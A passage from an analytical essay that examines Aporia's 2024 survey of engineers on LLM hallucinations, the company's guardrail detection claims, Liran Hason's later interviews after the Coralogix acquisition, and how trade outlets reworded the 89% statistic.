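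Aporia also published nothing on whether the problems can be fixed. It reported how many engineers had trouble with their models but not how many had solved it. Some of the problems surely were fixable, since a team can repair a broken data feed in an afternoon. Hallucinations are harder, and by July 2024 Aporia was describing them as "inherent" in any application built on a language model. A problem can be both inherent and "fixed" if "fixed" means that other software catches the false answer before a customer reads it. The model is then as unreliable as before, and the company has to keep the other software running for as long as it uses the model.

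The survey's evidence that companies need observability tools is the opinion of engineers who work with these models. Their opinion has some value because they know their own work best, but it doesn't show whether the tools work. Aporia's remark that some enterprises use no automated monitoring implies that others do, yet 93% of engineers had trouble at least weekly. Monitoring may well have helped many of them find the trouble sooner. To show that, Aporia would have needed to compare companies with and without monitoring, and it published no such comparison.

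Observability is also the wrong product for the result Hason promised, because guardrails are what block false answers. Even perfect guardrails would hardly lower the 89% figure, because the model behind them would still hallucinate, and engineers who read the guardrails' log would see more of its hallucinations than before.

### Hason's articles and the 94% claim

Hason didn't cite the survey in his February 2024 article on responsible AI or in his mid-2024 article on retrieval-augmented generation. In the second article, he called hallucinations inevitable for now and put them at 3% to 10% of chatbot answers. SiliconANGLE's *AI hallucinations* (2024) had given the same range that February, in very similar words and without naming a source.

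The range of 3% to 10% was a better choice than 89% for an article about how often chatbots go wrong, because it is a hallucination rate. It is also much less alarming. A reader who learns that a chatbot gets at least nine answers in ten right might sensibly decide to use it for some tasks and not others.

Meanwhile Aporia began to publish figures for its own product. On 29 May, Aporia (2024) announced guardrails for "multimodal" AI, which handles sound and images as well as text, and claimed that the guardrails could detect and mitigate 94% of hallucinations before they reached users. In the announcement Hason said that AI is unreliable by itself, "as many engineers are discovering". He may have had the survey in mind, but he didn't mention it.

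The 94% is a claim about whether a remedy works, which the survey didn't measure. It is hard to assess because Aporia described no test in the announcement. It didn't state which model produced the hallucinations, how many there were or who decided what counted as one. Suppose the claim is right and a company's chatbot gives 1,000 answers a day. At Hason's rates of 3% to 10%, the chatbot would produce 30 to 100 hallucinations a day, and about 2 to 6 of them would still reach customers. That would be a large improvement, and probably worth paying for, but the chatbot would not be "free of hallucinations".

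On 17 July, Aporia (2024) released a benchmark of its guardrails against other products:

| Product | Share of hallucinations detected | Missed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Aporia Guardrails | 98% | 2 |
| GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model | 94% | 6 |
| NeMo Guardrails, from the chip maker NVIDIA | 91% | 9 |

Aporia's own figure had risen from 94% to 98% in seven weeks. Aporia may have improved the product, or the two figures may come from different tests, since the May announcement was about multimodal AI. In May, Aporia had described itself as the "sole provider of real-time hallucination mitigation", which is hard to reconcile with a benchmark against a competitor's guardrails.

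These percentages measure recall, the share of real hallucinations that a checker catches. A checker can easily raise its recall by blocking more answers, including good ones, and one that blocked everything would score 100%. So a buyer also needs to know how often the checker blocks a good answer, and Aporia gave no figure for that in either press release. The chatbot with 1,000 answers a day and a hallucination rate of 3% gives 30 hallucinated answers and 970 good ones. If the guardrails catch 98% of the hallucinations but also block 5% of the good answers, they will stop about 29 bad answers and 49 good ones. Most of the customers who got a refusal or a rewritten reply would then have been better off without the guardrails. The 5% is invented, and Aporia's real figure may have been much lower.

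Aporia did report that its checks took 0.34 seconds on average. Speed matters in live use because a customer on the phone won't wait long for a second program to approve each sentence. If the benchmark was sound, speed may have been a better reason to choose Aporia over GPT-4o than the four-point difference in detection.

ISRAEL21c's *New tech prevents GenAI hallucinations like ‘eat rocks’* stated the 94% figure as fact, without telling readers that it came from the company selling the product. Krietzberg attributed it to Aporia in *Exclusive Interview*, which the newsletter The Deep View published in August 2024.

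Hason told Krietzberg that he couldn't foresee a world in which guardrails were unnecessary, and that they become more vital as AI becomes more powerful. He was thinking of assistants connected to a person's phone, car or house, where a better model should make fewer mistakes but a single one could do more damage than a wrong answer in a chat window. He thought even a system as intelligent as a person would need limits: "human beings also have edge cases. We have prison for that, right?" The argument is reasonable, but it depends on how much harm one mistake can do, and Aporia's survey has no figures on that.

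Hason also hoped for regulation requiring companies to have appropriate guardrails. Such a law would have brought Aporia customers, though people with no commercial interest have asked for similar rules.

### After the sale to Coralogix

When Coralogix bought Aporia in December 2024, it put Hason and his co-founder Alon Gubkin in charge of a new research centre, Coralogix AI, and planned to double the number of staff within two years. In his statement on the sale, Hason talked about trust and security and did not cite any figures from the survey.

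Hason set out his case at greatest length in *Why we need AI guardrails*, a Deep View podcast with Krietzberg released on 4 March 2025. The survey doesn't come up in it. He relied on what customers had told him and on well-known failures, such as the Air Canada chatbot that made up a refund policy, which led to a legal dispute for the airline. A case like that shows a hallucination doing harm, which the survey's 89% figure can't show.

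Hason told Krietzberg that a typical large company has identified 200 to 300 possible uses for AI, is working on five to 12 of them, and has one or two in live use. He attributed the gap to reliability problems. He said companies build something quickly, try it on a few employees and realise that it isn't safe enough to release.

That explanation fits only the last part of the drop. If a company has 250 ideas and is working on eight, it hasn't started on the other 242, so hallucinations can't have put anyone off those. Probably nobody had the time or money to try most of them. Unreliable output could explain why only one or two of the eight went live, but so could cost or a lack of interest from the employees who tried them.

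In the January 2024 survey release, Hason warned companies that had already deployed AI and were having trouble with it. By 2025 he was mostly addressing companies that couldn't get their projects into use at all. When Coralogix launched its AI Center, a product for monitoring a company's AI applications, he called a central place to observe and manage them "the key missing piece" for launching them, APMdigest reported. Techstrong AI's synopsis of another interview gave his view that many projects stall before production without proper oversight. Both arguments are reasons to buy much the same product, and both could be true of different companies.

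Krietzberg recalled in the podcast that in 2023 Hason had decided against using AI to check AI, because the checker might make the same mistakes as the model. Hason replied that his researchers had since found that they needed AI to identify hallucinations effectively. For the guardrails, they trained several small language models, each to detect one kind of problem. The customer chooses whether the software blocks the answer, replaces it with a prepared reply or rewrites it without the offending part when a problem is detected. Hason's claim was more careful and more believable than the one in the release. He said that some errors would still get through, because "there's no 100%", and that observability was there to catch what the guardrails missed.

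One of Hason's examples shows that he was still using "hallucination" as broadly as Aporia had in the survey. A shopper asked a retailer's chatbot about one-day delivery, and it replied that the retailer didn't offer it yet but that its main competitor had since 2020. Hason called this a hallucination, although he didn't suggest that any of it was false. The retailer had good reason to want the answer blocked, but most researchers would not call it a hallucination if it was accurate. An engineer at that retailer who used the word as Hason did could have counted toward the 89% because of this answer, even if it was true.

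Coralogix has also become more cautious. In an undated guide to hallucinations, it says that no single detection method is sufficient and advises readers to combine automated checks with human review.

As of 2026 Hason is still vice-president of AI at Coralogix, according to WeAreDevelopers' *Liran Hason*, a profile for a developers' conference. At that conference in July he gave a talk, *What 500+ Production Environments Taught Us About Shipping AI Agents*, which drew on his company's experience of running its AI agent, Olly, for hundreds of organisations. That experience is probably more useful evidence for an engineer than a survey, because Hason's team can see what went wrong, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

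### How the wording changed in the press

AIwire and Mission Critical reprinted the release, and Jones covered it in a Fortune newsletter on the day it came out. CDOTrends' *Can AI Be Trusted?* (2024) paraphrased it twelve days later. Unite.AI, another trade site, also paraphrased it, and neither site questioned the method. Techopedia's *Are AI Hallucinations Still a Problem in 2024?* (2024) picked up the 89% later in the year. The figure itself never changed, but the description of what it measured did:

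| Outlet | What the 89% is a share of | Change from the release |
|---|---|---|
| AIwire | Engineers "in companies that use LLMs and generative AI models" | None |
| Mission Critical | The same in the text; "generative models" in the headline | The headline counts models instead of engineers |
| Jones, in Fortune | Engineers "who work with generative AI" | Describes the engineer's own work instead of the employer's |
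| CDOTrends | Engineers in companies using these models | None for the 89%, but other findings changed |
| Techopedia | "ML engineers" | Drops the condition about generative AI |

Mission Critical also left out the closing paragraphs about Aporia and its products, which AIwire kept. Mission Critical's readers therefore had less evidence of the company's interest, though they could still have guessed at it from Hason's remark about "the correct observability tools".

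Jones did the most to warn readers. She explained that Aporia sold tools to reduce hallucinations and was therefore "not exactly an unbiased source", and she made her conclusion conditional on the survey being "even remotely accurate". Aporia was partly to blame for her changing the base, because the release opens by describing the respondents as engineers working with generative AI.

Her warning was only about Aporia's motives, though. She also compared the 89% with measured hallucination rates, which would have been just as wrong if a university with nothing to sell had run the survey.

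CDOTrends applied the 89% to the same group as Aporia had, but made other findings sound worse. Aporia had written of a "widespread trend" of hallucinations and bias, which can simply mean that they are common. CDOTrends changed this to a "growing trend", although Aporia had published no earlier figure to show growth. CDOTrends also said that the problems behind the 93% ranged from technical glitches to hallucinations. That is likely, but Aporia hadn't broken the 93% down by type of problem.

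CDOTrends made a smaller change to the wording of the 88% finding. In the release, engineers were "stating" that they are oblivious to problems without real-time observability. CDOTrends wrote that they "acknowledge their obliviousness", which implies that the claim is true and presents an opinion from a vendor's survey as an admission.

Techopedia's article, published a few months later, names Aporia as the source once but doesn't mention what the company sold. The list of key takeaways at the top gives the 89% without Aporia's name and applies it to machine learning engineers in general. Many of these engineers work on fraud detection or sales forecasts and may not be responsible for any language model. If only 600 of Aporia's respondents worked at companies using generative AI, the 89% would be about 53% of everyone in the survey.

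Techopedia then used the figure to support advice to the public. Soon after citing it, the article gives "the prevalence of these hallucinations" as the reason users shouldn't trust chatbots as sources of information, but the 89% doesn't measure that prevalence. The advice to check a chatbot's claims against a reliable source was sound in 2024, and the article's opening example supports it better: Google's search AI recommending glue to keep the cheese on a pizza.
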